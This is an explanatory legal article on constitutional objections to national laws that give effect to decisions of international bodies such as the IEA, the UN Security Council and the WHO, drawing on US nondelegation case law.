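# Constitutional objections to domestic laws that follow international bodies' decisions

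## What does it mean for a domestic law to follow an international body's decision?

Under some national laws, a decision by an international body changes what people and companies may legally do. If an international energy agency finds an oil shortage, for example, the government may be allowed to impose emergency fuel controls. If the United Nations votes for sanctions against a country, ordinary trade with that country may become a crime. Governments write such laws because they have promised other governments to act together, often at short notice, and passing a new statute for each decision would take too long. Critics object that the laws give away lawmaking power, surrender sovereignty or put decisions beyond voters' control.

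Three bodies come up often in the debate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) was founded in November 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Its members agree to hold oil stocks and to help one another in a shortage. The UN Security Council has fifteen member states, five of them with permanent seats and a veto, and it can require every UN member to impose sanctions. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency. Its Director-General can declare an international public health emergency and recommend how states should respond.

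*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) defines international delegation as an arrangement in which at least two states give an international body authority to decide or act on their behalf. This grant of authority distinguishes a delegation from a commitment. A treaty in which states promise to cut a pollutant contains only commitments, but if it also creates a council that can later add pollutants to the list, the states have delegated authority to the council. The annual summits of the big industrial democracies involve almost no delegation because the leaders have granted the group no authority in advance.

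The definition covers both binding decisions and non-binding recommendations. Under the IEA's founding instrument, a Governing Board on which every participating country sits can make either, and its decisions bind those countries unless the rules provide otherwise. The Security Council also has both powers, and the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions but not its recommendations. A state may decline to follow the WHO's emergency recommendations without breaking any legal duty. Some American lawyers use a narrower definition. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a Harvard Law Review note, limits "international delegation" to federal authorizations that let an international entity create obligations with the force of US domestic law. Most of what the WHO does would not count as delegation under that definition.

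### Binding on the state, binding on people

An international body's decision can bind a state without changing its national law, because international law mostly sets duties between states. If a state ignores a binding decision, other governments may protest, retaliate or take it before an international court, but a company inside that state still answers to national law, which may not have changed. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that international law generally leaves each nation to choose how to carry its commitments into its own legal system. A country that never does so breaches its obligations to its treaty partners, but its courts continue to apply the existing domestic law.

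A treaty or decision is self-executing when courts apply it as domestic law without further legislation. *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley 2009) recounts that American courts have distinguished self-executing treaties from others since *Foster v. Neilson* in 1829. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which concerned a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Courts decide whether a provision is self-executing by looking at its text and at any condition the Senate attached when it consented to the treaty. According to Mulligan, lower courts have held or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create criminal liability, because those powers belong to Congress. A ban backed by prison sentences would therefore probably need a statute in the United States, even if the treaty's drafters clearly wanted it to apply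 at once.

The question of self-execution arises both for a treaty's text, which the Senate has read and approved, and for decisions that a treaty body makes years later, which the Senate has not. In *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence*, Harrison argues that a tribunal's rulings under a treaty bind the United States internationally but have no domestic effect of their own. Bradley holds essentially the same view. Harrison rejects an argument that treats these rulings like the treaty's text: the treaty is the law of the land and authorizes the tribunal to settle disputes, so the tribunal's ruling binds American judges, much as a regulation does when an agency issues it under a valid statute.

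Conversely, a legislature can attach penalties to an international body's recommendation that binds no state. Bradley and Kelley describe a similar step between two international regimes. The Codex Alimentarius Commission publishes non-binding food standards, but a World Trade Organization agreement turned them into presumptive rules, so a country that wants stricter standards must produce scientific evidence of a risk. To know how a decision will affect a company, one therefore has to read the domestic law that refers to it.

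### Four forms of domestic link

Suppose a treaty creates a Solvents Commission with power to ban dangerous industrial solvents, and all member states promise to carry out its bans. On 1 March the Commission votes to ban a solvent called T-40. Alder Coatings, a paint maker in one of the member states, uses T-40. If that state has no law on the subject, Alder may keep using it, and the state is in breach of the treaty.

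The link is weakest when a statute allows, but does not require, the environment minister to prohibit a solvent once the Commission has banned it. On 2 March nothing has changed for Alder. The minister can study the Commission's reasons, hear the paint industry and refuse, which puts the state in breach of its international obligations but does not put Alder in breach of domestic law. If the minister signs an order, Alder must obey from the date in the order, and any lawsuit it brings will challenge the minister's act. The signature is a domestic confirmation, a step in which a national authority must approve an international decision before it binds people at home.

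If the law says "must, within thirty days" instead of "may", the minister no longer has a choice. Alder still receives a national order that it can read and challenge, and T-40 stays legal until the order takes effect. But the company's lawyers know on 1 March that the order is coming. A minister who misses the deadline now breaks national law as well as the treaty, and a court may be able to order the minister to sign.

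Under a dynamic reference, no order is needed. The statute makes it an offence to use any solvent on the Commission's list "as amended from time to time". Once the Commission adds T-40 to its list on 1 March, Alder commits an offence if it uses T-40 in its next batch of paint, although no national official has signed anything and perhaps none knows of the vote. The legislature can still lift the ban by repealing the reference or exempting T-40, but the ban applies until it does so, whereas under the permissive statute the ban needed a national act to begin.

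The link is strongest when the constitution gives decisions of certain international bodies direct effect, so that national courts apply them as law without any solvents statute. A neighbour with poisoned well water could then sue Alder and rely on the Commission's decision itself. The European Union comes closest to this in practice, because national courts must often ask the European Court of Justice what EU law means and then apply its answer in the case before them. Bradley and Kelley count such a delegation as greater than one that binds only states, because the international body can use domestic enforcement mechanisms. Direct effect is also harder to end than a statute, since ending it may take a constitutional amendment or withdrawal from the treaty, while an ordinary majority can repeal a statute.

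These forms describe how a decision enters domestic law, but not how much of the law the decision supplies. The legislature might write the whole T-40 ban in advance, including penalties and exemptions, and leave the Commission only to declare that contamination has passed a stated level. Lawyers call this contingent legislation, meaning a complete law that takes effect when a specified event occurs. If the law instead bans every solvent on a list that the Commission can extend, the Commission writes part of the rule.

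### Static and dynamic reference

A statute can also make a static reference, adopting the Commission's list without following the Commission's later decisions. If the offence covers solvents on the list "as it stood on 1 January", the March vote does not affect Alder, and T-40 stays legal until the legislature updates the date.

Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law and the Constitutional Regulation*, treats the difference between static and dynamic references as decisive. Larkin, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticises laws that follow foreign ones. But he finds no delegation of lawmaking power in a static reference, because the House, the Senate and the President all had the borrowed text available when they approved the bill, just as if it had been copied out in full. With a dynamic reference, they approve text that does not yet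 exist and that an outsider can keep revising. His main example is the Lacey Act, a federal statute that makes it a crime to import animals or plants taken in violation of a foreign country's law. When that country changes its logging or fishing rules, the scope of the American offence changes too.

A few words can turn a static reference into one that follows later changes. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* defines the agreement in its title as the text signed in Paris on 18 November 1974, and a schedule to the Act contains a copy. That reference alone would be static, but the definition adds "and any amendment of that Agreement", so the copy in the schedule may no longer be current.

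Legislatures may choose dynamic incorporation to save effort, gain access to better rules, or solve problems that no state can solve alone (Dorf 2008, *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*). A static list needs a new vote each time the science changes, and a state that updates its list late will have different rules from its treaty partners. Dorf accepts, however, that dynamic incorporation delegates lawmaking power.

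### The three objections

The nondelegation objection comes from the US Constitution, which vests "all legislative Powers" it grants in Congress. Critics argue that Congress has transferred some of that power if an international body decides what the law requires. When Congress delegates to a domestic agency, courts require only an intelligible principle, meaning enough guidance from Congress that the agency's discretion does not count as legislative power. Lawyers disagree about whether the same test should apply to a body outside the government.

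The sovereignty objection is that the state gives up a power of self-government that it must keep. Larkin makes this objection by pointing out that the colonists fought a revolution to end foreign rule, and that the Declaration of Independence condemned the king for subjecting them to "a Jurisdiction foreign to our Constitution". Every treaty limits a state's freedom of action, so the objection must rest on more than that limit.

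The accountability objection is that voters cannot identify, reward or remove the people who made the decision. Larkin notes that when Congress passes a law in the usual way, each chamber and the President must take a public position, and voters can remove them after two, four or six years. U.S. voters cannot vote out members of the Solvents Commission.

Critics often raise all three objections together, but a law can pass one and fail another. In a hypothetical statute that Harrison uses, Congress lets a panel drawn from an association of American law schools decide conclusively what the Clean Air Act means. The sovereignty objection does not apply because no foreign power is involved, yet Harrison considers the statute clearly unconstitutional because it gives the power to decide cases to the wrong body. Congress could misplace the power to write rules in the same way. Contingent legislation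 can produce the reverse result. If Congress drafts the solvent ban in full and the Commission merely reports whether a measured concentration has crossed a stated number, Congress gives up very little discretion, but a defender of sovereignty would still object that a foreign vote brings an American criminal law into effect.

Whether the state can back out matters more to the sovereignty objection than to the other two objections. Dorf argues that a dynamic reference comes closer to a cession of sovereignty as it becomes harder to revoke. A reference that Congress could repeal next week cedes little sovereignty, but it may still leave Alder's workers unsure whom to blame for their plant's closure, since their representatives can point to the Commission, which is not elected. If a country adopts direct effect by constitutional amendment, a nondelegation challenge would largely fail because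 the constitution itself now authorizes the transfer. Bradley and Kelley mention that several European countries amended their constitutions as they integrated into the EU. The sovereignty objection is strongest when direct effect is adopted this way, because the arrangement is so hard to undo.

Delegation can remain a problem even when voters can hold officials accountable. Suppose the Commission acts only by unanimous vote and each state sends an elected minister who votes in public. Alder's workers would know whom to punish at the next election, but their legislature would still not have written the rule. The usual worry is that foreigners will control an international body, but domestic leaders could control one too. Harrison points out that a President and Senate who wanted a compliant tribunal could create one by treaty with a few uninterested and pliable countries. He cites the International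 Whaling Commission, where Japan won support partly by encouraging countries with no whaling of their own to join and vote with it. Such a tribunal would give American leaders the rulings they wanted and let them shift the blame abroad, without subjecting Americans to any foreign will.

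## How do national laws give effect to decisions of the IEA, the Security Council and the WHO?

The treaty that created the IEA lets the agency's staff trigger emergency oil measures, which governments can stop only with a large majority. The Security Council and the WHO follow different procedures. For all three bodies, national laws add further steps before a decision applies to a company or a citizen.

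### The oil-sharing trigger

Sixteen governments signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris on 18 November 1974. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977), they applied it provisionally from that day, as far as their existing laws allowed, and it came fully into force for the first group in January 1976. Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the text on Latvia's legal portal, includes amendments up to February 2022. Members must hold emergency reserves, now set at 90 days of net oil imports, and keep a programme ready for cutting oil use. In an emergency, they must cut oil use and share the remaining oil.

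If IEA members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7% of their normal consumption, each country must cut its own consumption by 7%. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. Normal consumption means the daily average over four recent quarters. If the group normally burns 40 million barrels a day, the thresholds are losses of 2.8 million and 4.8 million barrels a day. If a single country loses more than 7%, it absorbs the first 7% itself and the other members make up the rest.

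The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, consults oil companies and finds that a shortage of the required size has occurred or can reasonably be expected.
2. Within 48 hours the Management Committee, made up of senior officials from every member, meets to check the data. It has another 48 hours to report.
3. Within 48 hours of that report the Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, meets to review the finding.
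4. The Board then has 48 hours to cancel the measures, limit them or change the deadline. If it does not, every member must put them into effect within 15 days.

No government has to vote for the measures at any stage. To cancel them in a group-wide shortage, the Board needs a special majority. Each country has three general votes, plus further votes for its share of oil consumption, so the United States has 45 in all, Japan 17 and Luxembourg 3. Likumi.lv's text lists 30 countries with 190 votes in total. (It omits Latvia, now a member, and Norway, which takes part under a special agreement.) Cancellation requires 60% of all the votes, or 114, and also 68 of the 90 general votes, which means at least 23 countries. Any eight countries can therefore block cancellation. The United States, Japan, Germany and France together can also block it, because the other 26 countries have only 109 votes.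 When the shortage affects a single country, cancellation requires the votes of 27 of the 30 countries.

The founders chose this design because of the 1973–74 oil crisis. The industrial countries then belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which needed unanimity to act, so one opponent could prevent a joint response. The IEA's history of its first twenty years calls the Secretariat's power "a significant innovation in international organization practice". The power was meant to keep politics out of the decision when members would be competing for oil.

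The finding still involves judgement. The Secretariat can calculate normal consumption from monthly statistics, but it has to estimate the coming shortfall from forecasts and information supplied by companies and diplomats, and consider its cause. In a letter of June 1980, Executive Director Ulf Lantzke told members that the system was meant for export cuts with political or economic motives, wars and major natural disasters, and not for ordinary market fluctuations, strikes or shortages that would soon end. The Governing Board later wrote this interpretation into the agency's emergency manual. Two equally large shortages can therefore have different legal results, depending on how the staff explain them.

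A country that thinks the Secretariat is wrong to do nothing can ask it for a finding. If the Secretariat makes none within 72 hours, the country can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Board. On this route, the measures start only if the governments on the Board vote for them by ordinary majority.

The measures end in a similar way. When the Secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the threshold, they lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them. If the Secretariat does not find this, the Board needs a special majority to end them. A government that wants to stop rationing may therefore have to persuade either the Secretariat or at least 22 other countries.

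The treaty also limits what the Board can demand. The Board can apply existing obligations by majority vote, but new obligations generally require unanimity, as do emergency measures the treaty does not mention. A member can withdraw on twelve months' notice. This is little help to a government facing a 15-day deadline, but it means the commitment is not permanent.

### From the treaty to the oil company

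Article 66 requires each member to take the measures needed, including legislation, to carry out the Agreement and the Board's decisions. The treaty itself does not bind companies or individuals. The IEA's volume on its origins describes three ways members gave themselves the necessary powers. Some parliaments granted them when they ratified the Agreement, some passed laws specifically authorising the actions it required, and most members relied at least partly on general energy-emergency laws.

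In an activated emergency, the agency would first ask oil companies to volunteer, either by rearranging their own deliveries or by offering cargoes that the agency could match with countries short of oil. If the offers fell short, the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of government representatives, could decide that compulsory deliveries were necessary. The governments concerned would then have to instruct their companies directly. According to the IEA's history, the committee's decision binds those governments, so the company would receive a national order whose content had largely been decided at the IEA.

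The Agreement contains no formal penalties for a government that refuses to comply. But each country's share of the available oil is calculated as if that country had built its reserves and cut its consumption as required, so a country that ignores these duties gets no extra oil to cover the difference.

### Stock releases in practice

By the time the history appeared in 1994, only one country had formally asked for the sharing system to be activated. In May 1979, during the disruption that followed the Iranian revolution, Sweden reported a shortfall above 7%, which apparently passed the numerical threshold. The Board found too little support for activation and sent the request back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased without the system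 being activated.

In March 1979 members responded to the wider crisis by agreeing to reduce their demand by about two million barrels a day, roughly 5% of their consumption, but they stated that this was a political commitment without legal force. The agreement set no national quotas, so it was hard to tell which countries had complied. In 1984 the Board created a procedure for coordinated stock releases, under which members consult and each government then decides what to contribute. The IEA's history acknowledges that this reversed the automatic design of 1974, since any action now requires a political decision. The procedure can also be used for shortages below 7%.

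The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026. The last was the largest, with all 32 members agreeing on 11 March to make 400 million barrels available after war in the Middle East had reduced oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. The IEA (2026) announced that each country would release its oil on a timetable suited to its own circumstances. Members then submitted individual plans, and the IEA (2026) reported that members in Asia and Oceania would start immediately and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March.

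By 15 October members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Some had released more than they had pledged, and the Board agreed to release the remaining 100 million or so promptly. This is very different from a compulsory cut within 15 days. The IEA's record shows that governments will act together on oil at short notice, but it is weak evidence that they would obey a staff finding they disliked.

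### New Zealand's petroleum emergencies

Under New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, a finding by the IEA Secretariat does not restrict petrol sales until ministers act, even if the Board lets the finding stand. Section 3 allows the Governor-General to declare a petroleum emergency if it "appears" that the country's obligations under the Agreement require emergency measures. The Executive Council, which consists of ministers, must approve the proclamation, and it takes effect when the government publishes it in the official gazette.

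A proclamation does not itself ration fuel, but allows the government to make regulations after the responsible minister has consulted representatives of the fuel producers and suppliers likely to be affected. The regulations may control who produces, buys, supplies or uses petroleum, but may not set its price. They must serve a treaty duty, either to reduce consumption in New Zealand or to supply oil to other members. The government cannot use these powers in a shortage that creates no duty under the Agreement, even if it badly affects New Zealand drivers.

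Once available, the powers are broad. Regulations made under them are valid even if they conflict with another Act of Parliament, and they can excuse a company for breaking contracts in order to comply. They can also create offences with fines of up to $10,000. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable after making them. All the regulations lapse when the Governor-General revokes the proclamation, which section 3 allows once the treaty obligations no longer require the powers.

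Because the Act uses the word "may", ministers can refuse to issue a proclamation, although New Zealand would then probably miss the treaty's deadline. Even without an emergency, the Act lets the minister order large fuel companies to hold stocks at the level required "by, or pursuant to," the Agreement. If the IEA changes that level, the amount the minister can require also changes.

### The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act

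The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 defines the "international energy program" more narrowly than New Zealand's law, which includes any amendment to the Agreement. The American definition covers the Agreement as signed in 1974, its annex on reserves, amendments that add member countries, and technical or clerical corrections. If the members rewrote the sharing rules, Congress would apparently have to change this definition before the President could rely on the new rules.

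Two powers in the Act depend on the Agreement. One, in section 161, allows the government to sell oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, its emergency store, if the President finds that either a severe energy supply interruption or the country's obligations under the program require a sale. The President can therefore sell oil in a severe shortage without waiting for the IEA.

Section 251 lets the President issue a rule requiring oil producers, refiners, shippers and distributors to do what is necessary to meet the country's duty to share oil. Before the rule can take effect, the President must find that this duty requires it and send both the rule and the finding to Congress. Oil companies would thus be following an American rule issued by the President. The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under approved voluntary agreements, since competitors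 that share cargoes might otherwise look like a cartel.

In both countries, the IEA's decision makes a power available, but a national official has to use it. Neither statute makes a Secretariat finding binding on a company by itself.

### Security Council sanctions

Once the Security Council has found a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. The Council must vote for these measures before they begin, with at least nine of its fifteen members in favour and no veto from a permanent member. The United States can therefore block any sanctions it opposes, but New Zealand cannot. If the Council sets no end date for sanctions, a single permanent member can also prolong them by vetoing a decision to lift them.

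In the United States, section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the President apply measures that the Security Council has decided on under Article 41 of the UN Charter and called on the United States to apply. The President "may" regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications to the extent necessary, notwithstanding any other law. Anyone who wilfully violates the President's order commits a crime. Congress set the penalties and the kinds of activity the President can restrict in advance, but left the target and timing to the Council and the President.

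Like the minister under the permissive solvents statute, the President can refuse to act. The United States would then break its duty under the Charter, but the Council's vote alone would not make it a crime to trade with the target. The President also cannot use section 5 to ban trade before the Council has acted, or because the Council has only recommended a ban. Other statutes may allow such a ban, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which depends on the President's own declaration of a national emergency.

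Section 5 also requires a foreign connection. It covers dealings that the United States, or people under its jurisdiction, have with a foreign country, its nationals or people inside it. It also covers dealings that involve property under American jurisdiction, a phrase that a lawyer might try to read broadly. But it would be hard to apply a section about relations with other countries to a sale of copper from a Montana mine to an Ohio factory, with no foreign party or interest.

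Congress kept more control over armed force. Under Article 43 of the Charter, states were to sign agreements promising troops to the Council. Section 6 of the 1945 Act lets the President negotiate such an agreement, but Congress must approve it by statute or joint resolution. After that, the President could supply the promised forces at the Council's call without asking Congress again. The section does not authorize the President to send more forces than promised in the agreement. No country has concluded an Article 43 agreement, so Congress has never given this advance approval. A 1949 amendment separately allows the President to lend the UN up to 1,000 military personnel for non-combat work.

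In the two sections, the same Congress treated two kinds of Council decision differently. It authorised sanctions in general terms before knowing their targets, but insisted on seeing the size and type of any military commitment before approving it.

### WHO emergencies and amended health rules

The WHO's emergency powers come from the International Health Regulations, which its members adopted in their present form in 2005. The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He must consult the country where the outbreak is happening and hear an emergency committee of experts, but neither has a veto. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus.

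The Director-General issues temporary recommendations with a declaration, for instance on screening travellers or keeping borders open. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless he extends them. A government that goes further than he recommends and seriously disrupts travel or trade must give the WHO its public health reasons. The Regulations impose this duty and, unlike the recommendations, bind the states that are party to them.

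National law can attach consequences to a WHO emergency declaration. A US quarantine rule, for instance, includes WHO-declared emergencies in its definition of a public health emergency, but American officials decide whether to detain anyone.

Amendments to the Regulations, like the IEA's trigger, bind a government that does nothing. An amendment adopted by the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, enters into force for every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time. States originally had eighteen months to do so, but amendments of 2022 shortened the period to ten months for later amendments. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments that the Assembly had adopted the year before. A state can reject an amendment on its own, whereas an IEA member that wants to stop a Secretariat finding needs the support of at least 22 others.

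The table sets out who can refuse at each point. "Breach" means a breach of the state's international obligations.

| Decision abroad | Who decides abroad | Who acts at home | May the home actor refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory oil measures, New Zealand | IEA Secretariat, unless a special majority of the Board cancels them | Governor-General, with ministers' approval | Yes, but refusal would probably be a breach |
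| Compulsory oil sharing, United States | The same | President, who must send the rule and finding to Congress | Yes, but refusal would probably be a breach |
| Coordinated oil stock release, United States | IEA member governments, by agreement | President, after finding that a sale is required | Yes; the statute does not compel a sale |
| Economic sanctions, United States | Security Council | President | Yes, but refusal is a breach |
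| Call for armed forces, United States | Security Council | Congress approves an agreement first; the President then supplies the forces | Congress may refuse to approve the agreement |
| Emergency health recommendations | WHO Director-General | National government | Yes, without breach |
| Amended health regulations | World Health Assembly | National government | Yes, if it gives notice in time |

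## Can the US Congress make a law depend on an international body's decision?

Congress can make a law start or stop applying when something happens abroad, and the Supreme Court has accepted such laws since 1813. The Court has never decided whether Congress may let an international body write a rule that binds people in the United States. A federal appeals court raised the problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) but did not settle it. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about presidents, agencies, coal producers and horse racing, and they disagree about which of these cases apply to international bodies.

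### Laws that wait for an event

In 1809 Congress banned trade with Britain and France, which were both seizing American ships. The ban lapsed in 1810, but under a new statute, if one country stopped violating America's neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the country that persisted. President Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had changed its policy. Britain had not, so trade with Britain became illegal again, and officials seized the cargo of the *Aurora*, which had come to New Orleans from Liverpool. The owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court held that Congress could revive an act conditionally as well as outright.

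*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that let sugar, coffee, tea and hides enter free of duty. If the President found that a country exporting these goods charged unfair duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties already listed in the statute would apply. The Court upheld the law because Congress had fixed the duties and the President only determined whether the condition for applying them had been met. Two justices thought the law gave the President too much power. He had to decide whether foreign duties were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", which takes more judgement than establishing a simple fact.

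Both statutes were contingent legislation, and they are good support for a law whose content Congress writes in full. A defender of a T-40 ban drafted that way could cite *The Brig Aurora* for the point that the triggering event may happen abroad. But the precedent is limited, because in 1810 and 1890 the President made the finding. The foreign governments were also setting their own trade policies and had not been asked to decide what Americans should be allowed to do.

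### How much guidance Congress must give

In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court went further and allowed the President to set tariff rates. The Tariff Act of 1922 told him to adjust duties by up to 50% either way, after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, to equalise production costs in the United States and the main competing country. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six under this power. The Court held that Congress may leave such decisions to others if it gives them an intelligible principle to follow.

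The Supreme Court has found the required "intelligible principle" missing only twice, both times in 1935 and both times in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central statute of the New Deal. One section let the President ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped beyond state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had given him no policy for deciding when to do so. The Act also let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and breaking a code became a crime once the President approved it. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court struck down this system, objecting that Congress had not defined fair competition.

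In *Schechter*, the scheme failed even though the President had the final decision on every code, because the statute set no standard for his decisions. An international delegation would have the same defect if Congress authorised an official to adopt "any rule the Commission recommends", with no specified subject or criteria, even if no rule took effect without that official's approval.

Courts have applied the test leniently ever since. The main recent example is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for the fund. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own expected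 revenue. Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap, and in early 2022 the rate was 25.2%.

Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress must put a numerical limit on any tax an agency collects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that a special rule for revenue would have odd results, because it would always strike down a statute with tight conditions but no number, yet uphold one with an enormous cap and no other guidance. She found enough guidance in the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" for the programme, which sets a floor and a ceiling, and in the statute's descriptions of who may benefit and which services qualify.

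Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented on the ground that Congress itself must decide how much to tax. In his earlier dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), he had proposed replacing the intelligible principle test with a narrower list of permitted arrangements. Congress could let others fill in details, make a rule depend on a finding of fact, or assign work that is not legislative. Contingent legislation would still be allowed under this approach, but a dynamic reference to a Commission's list would be much harder to defend, since choosing which solvents to ban is more than a detail.

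Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately. He defended the intelligible principle partly because the elected President directs most of the officials who receive delegated power. He was more troubled by delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. His reasoning, though about American agencies, suggests that he would be at least as troubled by delegations to an international body, whose head the President cannot dismiss at all.

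Lower courts are still bound by the lenient intelligible principle test. In June 2026 the Court refused to hear a Georgia refrigerants company's challenge to a 2020 statute that requires an 85% cut in the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, by 2036. According to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, the case offered a chance to modify or replace the test. The refusal left the test unchanged but set no precedent.

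### When the recipient is outside the government

Courts are stricter when Congress gives power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this rule to two coal cases. The first, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a 1935 statute that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that bound every other producer in the district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could regulate their own competitors. It relied on the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee as well as the separation of powers.

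Congress tried again with a statute that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which set the prices.

*Currin v. Wallace* (1939), decided between the two coal cases, is less famous but closer to a law that depends on an international body's decision. Under the Tobacco Inspection Act, the Secretary of Agriculture could require official inspection and grading of tobacco at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. Warehouse owners and auctioneers argued that the growers were making law. The Court disagreed because Congress had written the regulation, whose terms the growers could not change, and had merely chosen not to apply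 it at a market without their consent.

*Currin* shows that private people may sometimes decide whether a federal rule takes effect. When they help write the rule, *Sunshine Anthracite* requires a government body to keep the final say. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court explained how little that final say may require of the government. A private non-profit company runs the telecommunications fund at issue and estimates the costs and revenues that determine each quarter's rate. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court found it enough that the company's recommendations need the agency's approval to take effect, "regardless of how freely given".

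Even a failure to object may count as approval. The FCC has fourteen days after publishing the rate to make further changes, and then the rate is "deemed approved". A drafter might copy this for the Solvents Commission, so that a ban would take effect unless an American official objected within two weeks. But the FCC has already reviewed the estimates before the fourteen days begin. The official would probably need to do some review of the ban too, and would certainly need the power to reject it.

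A lower court had objected to the combination of a broad delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the ordinary nondelegation doctrine prevents agencies from legislating, while the private nondelegation doctrine addresses a separate problem, non-governmental entities governing. A law therefore does not fail just because it comes close to breaking both rules.

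### The horse-racing cases

Appeals courts disagree about how early the government must intervene. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety. Four of its nine board members come from the racing industry. The Authority proposes rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency, and enforces them by investigating and fining people in the sport.

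In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the original Act unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any proposal that was consistent with the Act and could not change the rules itself. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. Three appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, then found the rule-making system valid, but the Fifth Circuit alone found the enforcement system invalid. According to TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA Other Steps Remain*, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments on 30 June 2025 and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, decided three days earlier.

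The reconsideration did not end the split. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again. It reasoned that an FTC judge, and then the FTC itself, can review any penalty from scratch, and that the FTC could make rules requiring the Authority to ask permission before it acts. Because the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, they also had to show that the Act could never operate constitutionally. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that *Consumers' Research* did not change its analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court considered investigating, fining and suing to be "quintessentially executive functions" and found that the FTC's review comes too late. A penalty takes effect at once unless someone pauses it, and an accused trainer may settle before the FTC sees the case.

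The federal government defends the Act. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself. Sauer and colleagues argued that the Authority's decision is therefore in effect a recommendation. They asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split by taking the Fifth Circuit case. The requests for review were still pending on 8 September 2026.

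The dispute between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits matters more for an international body's enforcement powers than for its rules. Suppose the Solvents Commission could send inspectors to Alder's American plant and fine the company, subject to later review by a federal agency. If courts applied the private nondelegation doctrine, the arrangement would be unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning but might survive under the Sixth Circuit's. Both courts would find it hard to uphold a dynamic reference if no American official ever reviewed the Commission's list.

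### Reading a statute for clear authority

A President may also try to carry out an international decision under an old, general statute. Courts can reject this under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive powers of great economic or political significance. The doctrine is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can satisfy it by stating the authorization more clearly.

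The latest test was the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for many countries. The Act allows the President to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency, but it does not mention tariffs. Six justices held that it does not authorise them. They reasoned that Congress ordinarily keeps the power to regulate separate from the power to tax, and grants the tariff power explicitly when it wants the President to have it.

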